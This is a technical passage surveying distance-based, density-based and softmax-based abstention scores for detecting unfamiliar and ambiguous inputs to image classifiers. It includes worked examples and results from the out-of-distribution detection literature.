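Suppose familiar inputs vary in two features, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. An input 3 units from its centroid along the first feature scores $(3/2)^2 = 2.25$. An input only 1.5 units away along the second scores $(1.5/0.5)^2 = 9$. Mahalanobis distance therefore ranks the second input as less familiar than the first, whereas plain distance ranks them the other way round. The threshold again comes from the scores of held-out familiar inputs.

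The formula also shows what softmax leaves out. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with this shared covariance, and all classes are equally common, the class probabilities are

$$p_k = \frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}M_k(f)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}M_j(f)\right)} .$$

Expanding $M_k$ gives a term $f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f$ that is the same for every class and cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are linear in $f$, like the logits of an ordinary last layer. In a two-class problem, squared distances of (2, 6) and (102, 106) both give a confidence of 0.88, but a distance rule with a threshold of 10 abstains only on the second input. Squared distances of (2, 2) give a confidence of 0.5, but the distance rule does not abstain because the input is close to both classes.

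Lee and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption indirectly by assigning each image to the class with the nearest centroid in Mahalanobis distance, which was about as accurate as softmax. For a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, the distance score reached an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.899 for confidence. Combining scores from several layers and nudging each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring raised the AUROC to 0.991, so much of the method's reputation comes from additions to the basic distance.

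The basic distance does less well when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced the problem to the covariance. They rewrote the distance as a sum over the principal directions of the features,

$$M_k(f) = \sum_d \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d} ,$$

where $\lambda_d$ is the variance in direction $d$ and $l_d$ is how far the input lies from the centroid in that direction. Dividing by the variance gives every direction about the same weight for familiar inputs, whether or not it helps to tell them from unfamiliar ones. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. They looked familiar in the rest, which still contributed much of the total and drowned out the difference.

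Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, also fits a single Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class. The score subtracts the distance $M_0$ under that Gaussian:

$$\min_k \left(M_k(f) - M_0(f)\right) .$$

In directions where the classes don't differ, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel. Using the relative distance raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images from 0.749 to 0.810, but softmax confidence already reached 0.801 on the same network. On a task with DNA sequences from unknown bacteria, the relative distance reached 0.690, the plain distance 0.531 and softmax confidence 0.665. The relative distance therefore improved more on plain distance than on softmax confidence. The correction became unnecessary in some large pretrained networks after further training on the familiar classes. With one such image model, plain distance reached 0.944 and relative distance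 0.931.

Other fixes change the covariance or the features. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also reports poor results for plain Mahalanobis distance on near-familiar images, and improves them by adjusting the covariance. Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the centroids and covariance, so the score depends only on the vector's direction. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes it among its methods.

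### Distance to the k-th nearest training example

A class may not form a single round cluster. For example, 7s with and without a crossbar might form two groups, with the class centroid in the empty space between them. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoided this problem by storing the features of every training image, each scaled to length 1. At test time, their method scales the new input's features the same way, computes their distance to every stored vector, and uses the $k$-th smallest distance as the score.

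This distance is a measure of how sparse the training data is. With $n$ training examples in $D$ dimensions, the usual nearest-neighbour estimate of density is

$$\hat q(f) = \frac{k}{n\, v_D\, r_k(f)^D} ,$$

where $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbour and $v_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Density falls whenever $r_k$ rises, so both rank inputs identically. A small $k$ makes the score sensitive to single stray examples, whereas a large $k$ reaches beyond small groups. Sun and colleagues chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class.

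They set the threshold so that the classifier accepts about 95% of familiar data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets it using a false-alarm rate $\alpha$. It computes the $k$-th neighbour distance for each of $n$ reference examples, sorts these distances and uses the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold, so a rate of 0.05 also gives 95%.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and rejected that hypothesis. This alone doesn't rule out Mahalanobis distance, since with thousands of examples a test can detect deviations too small to matter. The detection results are more informative. On a CIFAR-10 network with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour rule wrongly accepted an average of 29% of unfamiliar images over five datasets, compared with 38%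 for the Mahalanobis rule and 58% for the confidence rule. The Mahalanobis rule did better than the nearest-neighbour rule on three of the five datasets, including house numbers, where it accepted 9% of images and the nearest-neighbour rule accepted 28%. It did far worse on the other two, and accepted 84% of a set of photographs of places. The nearest-neighbour rule's error rate varied less across datasets.

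The training method mattered more than the choice between these two scores. The nearest-neighbour rule accepted only 11% of unfamiliar images after supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other classes away. Scaling features to length 1 was also important, which is a little surprising because unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors and scaling removes that difference.

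In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025) argue that a single distance threshold for all classes will reject too many familiar inputs from a spread-out class and accept too many unfamiliar ones near a compact class. Their method, SPADE, fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest nearest-neighbour distances within each class. The classifier abstains if an input's distance to its predicted class would be extreme for that class.

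### Density under one Gaussian per class

Separate covariances are another way to allow for classes of different shapes. The designer fits a Gaussian to each class and stores its mean $\mu_k$, its covariance $\Sigma_k$ and the share $\pi_k$ of training examples in the class. At test time, the density at the input's features is

$$q(f) = \sum_k \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(f;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k) .$$

Low density indicates an unfamiliar input, so the score is $-\ln q(f)$. To accept 95% of familiar inputs, the designer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of this score on held-out data. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, describes this density as one half of Deep Deterministic Uncertainty and softmax entropy as the other.

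Once the covariances differ, Mahalanobis distance alone no longer ranks inputs by density. As *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains, the full log density also contains the size of the covariance:

$$\ln \mathcal{N}(f;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}M_k(f) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\Sigma_k + \text{constant} ,$$

where $M_k$ now uses $\Sigma_k$. The extra term can be large. Take a class whose standard deviation is 10% larger than another's in each of 512 directions. At the same Mahalanobis distance, its log density is lower by $512 \times \ln 1.1$, or about 49. A single density threshold may therefore make the classifier abstain much more often on the wider class, even though its members are perfectly ordinary.

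Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class also takes more data. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix estimated from 500 vectors in 512 dimensions has no inverse. Lee and colleagues share one matrix across all classes, which for CIFAR-100 means estimating it from 50,000 vectors.

The table gives the storage needed for a network with 512 features and a training set of 50,000 images in ten classes. The counts are for full matrices.

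| Score | What the designer stores | Numbers stored | The classifier abstains when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | ten means | 5,120 | the nearest mean is too far |
| Mahalanobis distance | ten means, one covariance | about 267,000 | the nearest mean is too far after rescaling |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | all training features | 25.6 million | the $k$-th neighbour is too far |
| One Gaussian per class | ten means, ten covariances | about 2.6 million | the density is too low |

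Storage is seldom what decides the matter. Sun and colleagues note that approximate search finds neighbours within milliseconds even among billions of images.

### Why ambiguity barely registers

Suppose the digit classifier's training set includes 300 scrawls that could be a 1 or a 7, half labelled 1 and half labelled 7. The network gives a new scrawl of this kind nearly the same features as the old ones. The new scrawl's 50th nearest neighbour is one of these scrawls, a short distance away, so the classifier labels it instead of abstaining.

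The nearest-neighbour score doesn't use labels. Shuffling the labels of the 300 stored scrawls would leave every distance the same. Ambiguity consists of conflicting labels for similar inputs, so the score can't measure it directly. It can still flag ambiguous inputs that are rare. If the training set contained only 20 similar scrawls, the 50th neighbour would be a different kind of input, which may be far away.

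Scores that summarise a class by its mean can reject ambiguous inputs even when the training data contains similar ones. Suppose a single feature places clear 1s around −5 and clear 7s around 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of each class are scrawls around 0. Including the scrawls moves the class means to −4.75 and 4.75 and raises the standard deviation to about 1.5. A scrawl at 0 is then 3.2 standard deviations from both means, farther than almost any clear digit is from its own class mean. A Mahalanobis threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images rejects the scrawl, and so does a density threshold with one Gaussian per class. A nearest-neighbour threshold accepts it, because more training examples lie around 0 than at the outer edge of either group of clear digits. The first two thresholds reject the scrawl because they fit a single Gaussian to a class that contains two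 clusters, clear digits and scrawls. With a better model of the data, they would accept it.

### Scores that respond to ambiguity

A distance-based score can also detect conflicting labels if it compares classes. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) does this using the labels of an input's neighbours. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as nearest-neighbour regression on the network's intermediate layers. If half of the neighbours are 1s and half are 7s, the prediction has weak support, however close they are to the input.

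Jiang and colleagues' own Trust Score compares distances to different classes. For each class, their method first discards a fraction of the training examples in the sparsest regions, which may be outliers, and keeps the rest as a set $H_k$. If the classifier predicts class $\hat k$, and $k'$ is the nearest of the other classes, the score is

$$\xi = \frac{d(f, H_{k'})}{d(f, H_{\hat k})} ,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the closest remaining example. A high value supports the prediction. A clear 7 that lies 1 unit from the nearest 7 and 6 units from the nearest other digit gets a score of 6. A scrawl 2.0 units from the nearest 1 and 2.2 from the nearest 7 gets 1.1 if the prediction is "1", and 0.91 if it is "7".

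The ratio of the distance to the second-nearest class to the distance to the nearest loses some information about unfamiliar inputs. A shoe 40 units from one class and 43 from the next scores 1.08, so a strict threshold rejects it, as it would an ambiguous scrawl. But a handwritten "Z" might lie 5 units from the 2s and 20 from the next-nearest digit, giving a score of 4, which looks trustworthy. An ordinary distance rule could reject the "Z" because 5 units is unusually far for a 2.

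Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and under assumptions about how the classes are arranged, a classifier agrees with the best possible classifier when the Trust Score is high enough and disagrees with it when the score is low enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a low score indicates a mistake, since even the best possible classifier will often be wrong about a scrawl. In experiments on five small benchmark datasets, the score separated right from wrong predictions better than confidence did. For image networks, it gave little or no improvement, and the authors describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

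DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, responds to ambiguity in a less helpful way. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, replaced the softmax layer with centroids that the network learns during training. Each class has a weight matrix $W_k$ and a centroid $e_k$ of length $n$, and the network computes a similarity between 0 and 1:

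$$K_k = \exp\left(-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\|W_k f - e_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) .$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The classifier predicts the class with the largest $K_k$ and can abstain when that value is too low. The similarities don't have to sum to one, so they can all be close to zero for a shoe.

The values $K_k$ also drop for an ambiguous scrawl. DUQ trains each $K_k$ with a separate yes-or-no loss, which is lowest on average when $K_k$ equals the true probability of class $k$. For scrawls labelled "1" 55% of the time and "7" 45% of the time, the best values are therefore 0.55 and 0.45, which place the scrawls $1.09\sigma$ from the centroid for "1" and $1.26\sigma$ from the centroid for "7". Training pushes these scrawls away from both centroids even though they are familiar. A shoe that lands $1.09\sigma$ from its nearest centroid gets the same score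 of 0.55. For familiar inputs, DUQ's score thus behaves much like softmax confidence, even though it is computed from distance.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two overlapping groups of points, where DUQ's uncertainty is higher in the overlap. They acknowledge that DUQ has no formal way to separate uncertainty about ambiguous inputs from uncertainty about unfamiliar ones, and *probly* accordingly treats its score as a measure of total uncertainty. The similarities to the other classes might help separate them, because an ambiguous scrawl is moderately similar to two classes and a shoe may be similar to none, but the score uses only the largest similarity.

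A designer can add the four scores described earlier to a finished classifier, but DUQ requires changing how the network trains, which can be difficult. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a larger network at first failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and that training worked only after a change of method and careful tuning.

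### Feature collapse

All these scores need unfamiliar inputs to have unfamiliar features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use the term feature collapse for the failure of this condition, in which the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the features of familiar ones. If a shoe $x'$ gets exactly the same features as a clear 7 $x$, then

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad z(x') = W f(x') + b = W f(x) + b = z(x) ,$$

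where $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the last layer. The logits are equal, so confidence, entropy and energy are equal too. So is every distance to a centroid or a neighbour. No choice of threshold can make either family of rules abstain on the shoe and act on the 7.

Features don't have to match exactly for this to happen. If they differ by a small distance $\epsilon$, logit $k$ can differ by at most $\|w_k\|\epsilon$, where $w_k$ is the weight vector for that class. Familiar images differ from one another by more than that, so such a small difference doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar image. Pearce and colleagues estimated that such overlap accounted for 0.074 of the AUROC missing from a perfect score, which suggests that the problem is substantial in ordinary image networks.

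Collapse is a natural result of training for accuracy. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two input numbers, each usually between about −3 and 3, where the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second number, so it treats (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0), although no training example was close to (1, 1000). Whether that is a fault depends on what the numbers mean. If the second is a blood test result, the classifier should flag a value of 1,000, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The labels alone don't determine which case applies.

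Earlier layers may retain information that later layers discard. Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance often detected unfamiliar images better in lower layers than in the last one, so their score combines distances from several layers.

Poor detection alone is not evidence of collapse. While Ren and colleagues trained their network on DNA sequences, its test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, but the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The relative distance, computed from the same features, improved over the same period, so the features still held information separating familiar from unfamiliar sequences that the plain distance did not capture.

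### Keeping different inputs apart

A network avoids collapse if distances between features stay roughly in proportion to distances between inputs. The two-sided Lipschitz condition, or bi-Lipschitz condition, states this precisely. There must be constants $0 < L_1 \le L_2$ such that, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$L_1\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|f(x) - f(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\|x - x'\| .$$

The upper bound prevents a small change to the input from causing a large change in the features. A network that gives every input the same features would satisfy this bound, so the lower bound is needed to rule out such collapse by requiring different inputs to have different features.

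DUQ encourages both bounds with a penalty on the gradient of the summed similarities, which measures how fast the sum changes as the input changes:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_k K_k\Big\|^2 - 1\right)^2 .$$

The penalty grows when the gradient is too small or too large. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, the network trained with this two-sided penalty had high certainty near the training data and low certainty elsewhere. A one-sided penalty, which grows only when the gradient is too large, did much worse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, because the penalty controls sensitivity in only one direction at each input. A small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so the network could still be insensitive to changes in the other 3,071 directions.

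Spectral normalisation works on the weights instead. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and dividing the matrix by this number, or by a multiple of it, caps the stretching. The cap supplies only an upper bound. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that a block computes $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If spectral normalisation keeps the stretching factor of $g$ at or below some $c < 1$, then $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ differ by at most $c\|x - x'\|$. They can cancel only part of the difference between $x$ and $x'$, which gives

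$$(1-c)\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+c)\|x - x'\| .$$

The factors multiply across successive blocks. With ten blocks and $c = 0.5$, the lower constant is about 0.001 and the upper one about 58, so two different inputs can't have identical features, but their features may be very close.

SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, combines this treatment of the hidden layers with a last layer that approximates a Gaussian process. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced it, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) extended the account. The last layer gives each logit a variance as well as a value, and the variance increases with the distance between the input's features and those of the training data. Averaging the softmax output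 over that variance spreads the probability more evenly across the classes, so confidence can fall far from the data, where an ordinary ReLU network often becomes more confident. SNGP needs only one network and one forward pass, with little extra computation.

Full networks meet the two-sided condition only approximately. They reduce an image's 3,072 pixel values to 512 features, and any continuous function that does this for all possible pixel values must give some different images the same features. The lower bound can therefore hold only for a restricted set of images. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds networks whose bounds the designer sets directly and uses one in place of DUQ's gradient penalty.

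Even an exact guarantee would apply to distances between images' pixel values, which may not match the differences that matter. Moving a 7 three pixels to the left can change many pixel values, but the digit is still a 7. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a network to stay sensitive to such changes can make accurate classification harder.

### A guarantee for abstaining beyond a fixed distance

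Many networks are far from satisfying the upper bound, so a change to the input too small to see can move the features a long way. In *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2023) studied what abstention can achieve for such networks. Their classifier finds the nearest training example in feature space and returns its label if the distance is less than a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it abstains.

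They assume that someone alters an input without changing its true class, and that the alteration can move the features any distance, but only within a random subspace. In the simplest case, the subspace is a line through the original features in a random direction, and the altered features can be anywhere on it.

Without abstention, no classifier is safe even in this simplest case. Balcan and colleagues proved that, however the feature space is divided into two or more classes, almost all examples of at least one class are vulnerable to being moved far enough in a random direction, which leads to a wrong answer with a probability close to one half or higher. This is because at least one class fills no more than half of a large enough ball around the data, so a random point in the ball belongs to another class at least half the time. Separating the training classes more widely doesn't help,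 because the classifier must still assign every distant region to some class.

With abstention, most of that distant space becomes harmless. An altered input causes a mistake only if it comes within $\tau$ of a training example from the wrong class, and a random line through a high-dimensional space rarely does. Let $m$ be the number of training examples, $n_2$ the number of features, and $r$ the distance from the original input's features to the nearest training example of another class. If $\tau$ is small enough compared with $r$, the probability that the line contains a point the classifier gets wrong is at most

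$$m\left(\frac{\tau}{r}\right)^{n_2 - 1} .$$

With 50,000 training examples, 512 features and $\tau$ at half of $r$, the bound is about $10^{-149}$. The bound becomes useless as $\tau$ approaches $r$, and at $\tau = 0.98r$ it exceeds 1.

When the alteration can use a random subspace of $n_3$ dimensions, the bound becomes

$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r\sqrt{1 - n_3/n_2}}\right)^{n_2 - n_3} + m\,c_0^{\,n_2 - n_3} ,$$

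for constants $c > 0$ and $0 < c_0 < 1$ that the theorem doesn't specify. It still shrinks rapidly as long as $n_2$ is much larger than $n_3$ and the training set isn't exponentially large. An enormous training set would be a problem because its examples could surround the input so densely that every line passed close to one from the wrong class.

The crucial assumption is that the direction is random. Someone who could move the features straight towards a training example of another class would defeat the rule at any positive $\tau$, which is why Balcan and colleagues present their model as an abstraction. Atienza and colleagues' guarantee for SPADE allows movement in any direction but requires the upper Lipschitz bound, with constant $K$. Under that bound, with a chosen probability, either the classifier abstains or the alteration exceeds a minimum size proportional to $1/K$. The guarantee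 is therefore weak for networks that greatly amplify small changes, the case that Balcan and colleagues address.

A smaller $\tau$ makes mistakes on altered inputs less likely, but the classifier also abstains more on unaltered ones. Balcan and colleagues give a condition under which this cost stays low. Suppose that $N$ balls of radius $\tau/2$ cover all but a fraction $\delta$ of the familiar data, and that each ball has a probability of at least $\beta$. If the number of training examples satisfies

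$$m \ge \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{N}{\gamma} ,$$

then, with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, every ball contains a training example and the classifier abstains on at most a fraction $\delta$ of familiar inputs. Halving $\tau$ requires more and smaller balls, each with less probability. In a related bound, where doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its probability by at most $2^d$, halving $\tau$ raises the required number of examples by a factor of slightly more than $2^d$. For $d = 10$, that is over a thousand.

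In their CIFAR-10 experiments with features that a network had learned without labels, lowering $\tau$ from 3.0 to 2.0 cut the error rate on altered inputs from 40.7% to 26.2% but raised abstention on ordinary test images from 2.2% to 28.7%. If abstaining on an ordinary image is $c$ times as bad as a mistake on an altered input, the smaller threshold is worthwhile only when $c$ is below about 0.55. With features learned from labels, the same change cut the error rate from 60.5% to 33.4%. Abstention stayed at 0.0% because images of the same class lay so close together that the smaller threshold still covered them. An ordinary linear last layer, which never abstained, failed on 100% of altered inputs with either set of features.

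These error rates are far above the theoretical bound because many test images don't meet its condition that $\tau$ is small compared with $r$. With the network trained without labels, the nearest training example belonged to the wrong class for about 15% of images, so the classifier could misclassify them even unaltered. Balcan and colleagues dealt with this by deleting every training example that lay within a distance $\sigma$ of an example from another class. The deletion also makes the classifier abstain on ambiguous inputs. If the stored 1s and 7s that look alike are gone, a new digit that could be either has no close neighbours, and the classifier abstains on it as it would on an unfamiliar input such as a picture of a shoe. With $\tau = \sigma = 3.0$ and the features learned without labels, selective risk on ordinary images fell from 15.7% to 1.7%, while abstention rose from 2.2% to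 33.4%.

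## Both rules applied to the same inputs

A classifier with only two features is enough to compare the rules input by input. Suppose it has two equally common classes, A and B, whose features form round Gaussian clouds with centroids (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. For an input with features $(x_1, x_2)$, the log of the ratio of the class probabilities is

$$\ln\frac{p_B}{p_A} = \tfrac12\left[(x_1+2)^2 + x_2^2\right] - \tfrac12\left[(x_1-2)^2 + x_2^2\right] = 4x_1 ,$$

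so the probability of B is $1/(1+e^{-4x_1})$. The terms in $x_2$ cancel, which means that moving straight up or down never changes the probabilities. To keep miscalibration out of the example, assume that the softmax output equals these true probabilities.

The probability rule abstains when confidence is below 0.9, which is Chow's threshold if abstaining is a tenth as bad as a mistake. This happens when $|x_1| < \tfrac14 \ln 9$, or about 0.55, so the rule abstains in an infinite vertical strip between the classes. The distance rule abstains when the nearest centroid is more than 2.45 away. A circle of radius $r$ around a centroid contains a fraction $1 - e^{-r^2/2}$ of that class, which is 95% at $r = 2.45$. The distance rule therefore abstains everywhere outside two discs, one around each centroid.

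| Features | Kind of input | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Distance to nearest centroid | Probability rule | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | clear and familiar | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 0 | acts | acts |
| (0, 0) | ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 | abstains | acts |
| (8, 0) | unfamiliar, on one side | almost exactly 1 | almost 0 | 6 | acts | abstains |
| (0, 6) | unfamiliar, midway | 0.50 | 0.69 | 6.32 | abstains | abstains |

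The distance rule classifies the ambiguous input at (0, 0) instead of abstaining because such inputs are fairly common in training. Training examples are 27% as dense there as at a centroid. If the centroids were at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) instead, that figure would drop to 2%, the midpoint would be 3 units from both centroids, and the distance rule would abstain there too. The two rules therefore separate unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones cleanly only when the classes overlap enough for ambiguous inputs to be familiar.

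At (8, 0), the classifier is more confident than at the centroid of B, although an input from B would almost never fall there. The logit gap keeps growing with $x_1$, as it does along a ray in a ReLU network.

Both rules abstain at (0, 6), but the probability rule does so only because the input lies midway between the classes. Confidence and entropy there are the same as at (0, 0). One unit to the right, at (1, 6), confidence is 0.98 and the rule no longer abstains. A small error in the decision boundary has the same effect. If training tilted the boundary by six degrees around the origin, confidence at (0, 6) would rise to 0.92, for one class or the other depending on the direction of the tilt. Confidence at (0, 0) would stay at 0.50. The many training examples near the origin constrain the boundary there, but a slight tilt still makes a large difference to confidence far away.

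The example leaves out feature collapse, which could place a picture of a shoe at (2, 0), where both rules would classify it instead of abstaining.

### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing

Mukhoti and colleagues found the same split in trained networks. Standard image datasets contain few ambiguous images, so they built Dirty-MNIST, which combines the 60,000 training digits of MNIST with 60,000 artificial ones. To make an artificial digit, they encoded two real digits with a variational autoencoder, blended the codes, and decoded the blend into a new image. They then drew several labels for the image from the class probabilities predicted by an ensemble of digit classifiers. An image halfway between a 1 and a 7 could therefore appear in training with both labels, and cross-entropy loss keeps confidence low on such images. They also used disagreement within the ensemble to filter out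 images that resembled no digit.

They trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, as unfamiliar inputs. LeNet is an early, small convolutional network. VGG-16 is much deeper but has no residual connections. ResNet-18 has residual connections, and they added spectral normalisation to this network. For each network, they compared softmax entropy with the density of the features under one Gaussian per class. The table gives the AUROC for telling clothing from digits, including ambiguous digits.

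| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Entropy did about equally well in all three networks. It was low for most clean digits and high for the most ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing were spread over the same range as those for digits. In the ResNet, clothing had far lower density than any digits, while the densities of clean and ambiguous digits overlapped. A density threshold could therefore reject the clothing without rejecting ambiguous digits, but it couldn't distinguish ambiguous digits from clean ones.

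Density failed in LeNet, where it did worse than entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues also count VGG-16 as a failure because the densities of digits and clothing overlapped, although density still did better than entropy there. They attribute both failures to feature collapse. They note that separate densities rule out collapse, but overlapping densities can have other causes.

The experiment doesn't isolate what made the ResNet succeed, because the networks differ in depth and design as well as in spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues also made further changes to the ResNet to keep it sensitive to its input. For example, some of its shortcut connections would normally use only one position in each two-by-two patch, so they averaged over the whole patch instead. They also let spectral normalisation stretch vectors by a factor of up to 3 in each layer. The guarantee that different inputs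 keep different features holds only if the factor for each residual block is below 1, so it doesn't cover this network or explain the near-perfect AUROC found in the experiment.

### Five networks that disagree

A simpler experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues shows why entropy was unreliable on the clothing. The inputs are single numbers labelled 0 or 1. Inputs between −4.5 and −3.5 and between 3.5 and 4.5 are ambiguous because both labels occur there. Five trained softmax networks all had high entropy in these ambiguous regions. Between −2 and 2, where there were no training examples, entropy was high in some networks, low in others and intermediate in the rest. Whether an entropy rule abstains on an unfamiliar input can therefore depend on which of several equally good networks the designer trained.

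Averaging the softmax outputs of the five networks makes it possible to measure their disagreement. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the outputs of $M$ networks for one input, and $\bar p$ their average. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I .$$

The first part is the average entropy of the individual networks. The remainder, $I$, is called mutual information and is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities. Suppose two networks both give (0.5, 0.5) for an ambiguous input. The entropy of their average is 0.69, and so is the entropy of each network, so $I$ is 0. Now suppose that for an unfamiliar input, one network gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other gives (0.01, 0.99). The entropy of their average is still 0.69, but each network has an entropy of only 0.06, so $I$ is 0.64. In the experiment with five networks, mutual information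 was high only in the empty region, whereas the entropy of the average was high both there and in the ambiguous regions.

The formula also shows a limit of abstaining based on a single network's entropy. If an unfamiliar input and an ambiguous one have the same $H(\bar p)$, but the networks disagree more about the unfamiliar one, then its $I$ is larger and the networks' average entropy on it must be lower. At least one network therefore gives the unfamiliar input a lower entropy than the ambiguous one, and no entropy threshold can make that network abstain on the unfamiliar input and act on the ambiguous one. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a more general version that allows the two values of $H(\bar p)$ to differ slightly. They accept that there may be designs whose networks all agree about unfamiliar inputs, to which the argument does not apply.

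### A smaller gap on ordinary photographs

Density had a much smaller advantage when Mukhoti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are mostly unambiguous. Over 25 runs of a large residual network with spectral normalisation, density averaged an AUROC of 0.979 on house numbers and 0.913 on CIFAR-100. Entropy averaged 0.941 and 0.900 in the same network, and 0.944 and 0.894 in one without the normalisation. Within the normalised network, density therefore led by 0.038 and 0.013, compared with 0.169 in the ResNet on Dirty-MNIST.

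Their explanation, consistent with the caveat from Pearce and colleagues, is that entropy can indicate unfamiliarity only when few familiar inputs are ambiguous. However, the two experiments also involve different tasks, since one separates clothing from digits and the other separates two sets of photographs. The change in the gap therefore can't be attributed to ambiguity alone.

The photographs also allow a better test of spectral normalisation. Without it, density in the same residual network still scored 0.961 on house numbers and 0.909 on CIFAR-100. Density in VGG-16 scored only 0.893 and 0.866, and adding spectral normalisation barely changed those results. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that residual connections matter more than spectral normalisation. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, however, density beat entropy on Tiny ImageNet (photographs from 200 other classes) only when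 spectral normalisation was used. Density scored 0.781 without it, below the 0.815 for entropy, and 0.831 with it, just above the 0.826 for entropy.

Neither score worked well on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of objects that ImageNet classifiers weren't trained to recognize, chosen because they fool those classifiers. A ResNet-50 reached 0.594 with density and 0.507 with entropy, which is hardly better than guessing.

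In the two-class example, one Gaussian model supplied both the class probabilities and the distances. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that real features need separate models, because the Gaussians that best describe where the features lie generally don't give the best class probabilities. Their CIFAR-10 results support this. Predicting classes from the Gaussians was almost as accurate as using the softmax layer (95.9% against 96.0%), but the calibration error was nearly twice as large (4.1% against 2.2%). They therefore keep the softmax layer for ambiguity and use the Gaussians only for unfamiliarity.

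### Ambiguity in later experiments

The Dirty-MNIST experiment gives entropy an advantage on ambiguous digits, because softmax probabilities helped select and label them. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, object that this makes the dataset a circular test of abstention scores. They also found that 37% of its supposedly ambiguous images had unambiguous labels. The objection weakens the evidence that entropy detects ambiguity, but it doesn't affect the finding that density separates digits from clothing.

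Weiss and colleagues made ambiguous digits without using any of the scores under test. They trained autoencoders on two classes at a time, pushed the two classes' codes into separate clusters, and decoded points from between the clusters. Networks trained on a mix of these images and ordinary digits chose the more likely label for only 53% of the ambiguous test images, but ranked it in their top two for 98%. The images were therefore ambiguous between two classes, not just hard to recognise.

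The two scores still differed in which inputs they detected. Averaged over four network designs, entropy separated ambiguous digits from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.97, but clothing from ordinary digits with only 0.79. A Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.98 on clothing and 0.31 on ambiguous digits. Because 0.31 is well below 0.5, the ambiguous digits were usually scored as more familiar than the ordinary ones, perhaps because generated images vary less than real handwriting. Weiss and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on clothing and used digits as the unfamiliar inputs. When clothing was the unfamiliar input, their familiar test set contained no ambiguous digits, so confusion with those digits can't be the only reason that entropy does poorly on clothing.

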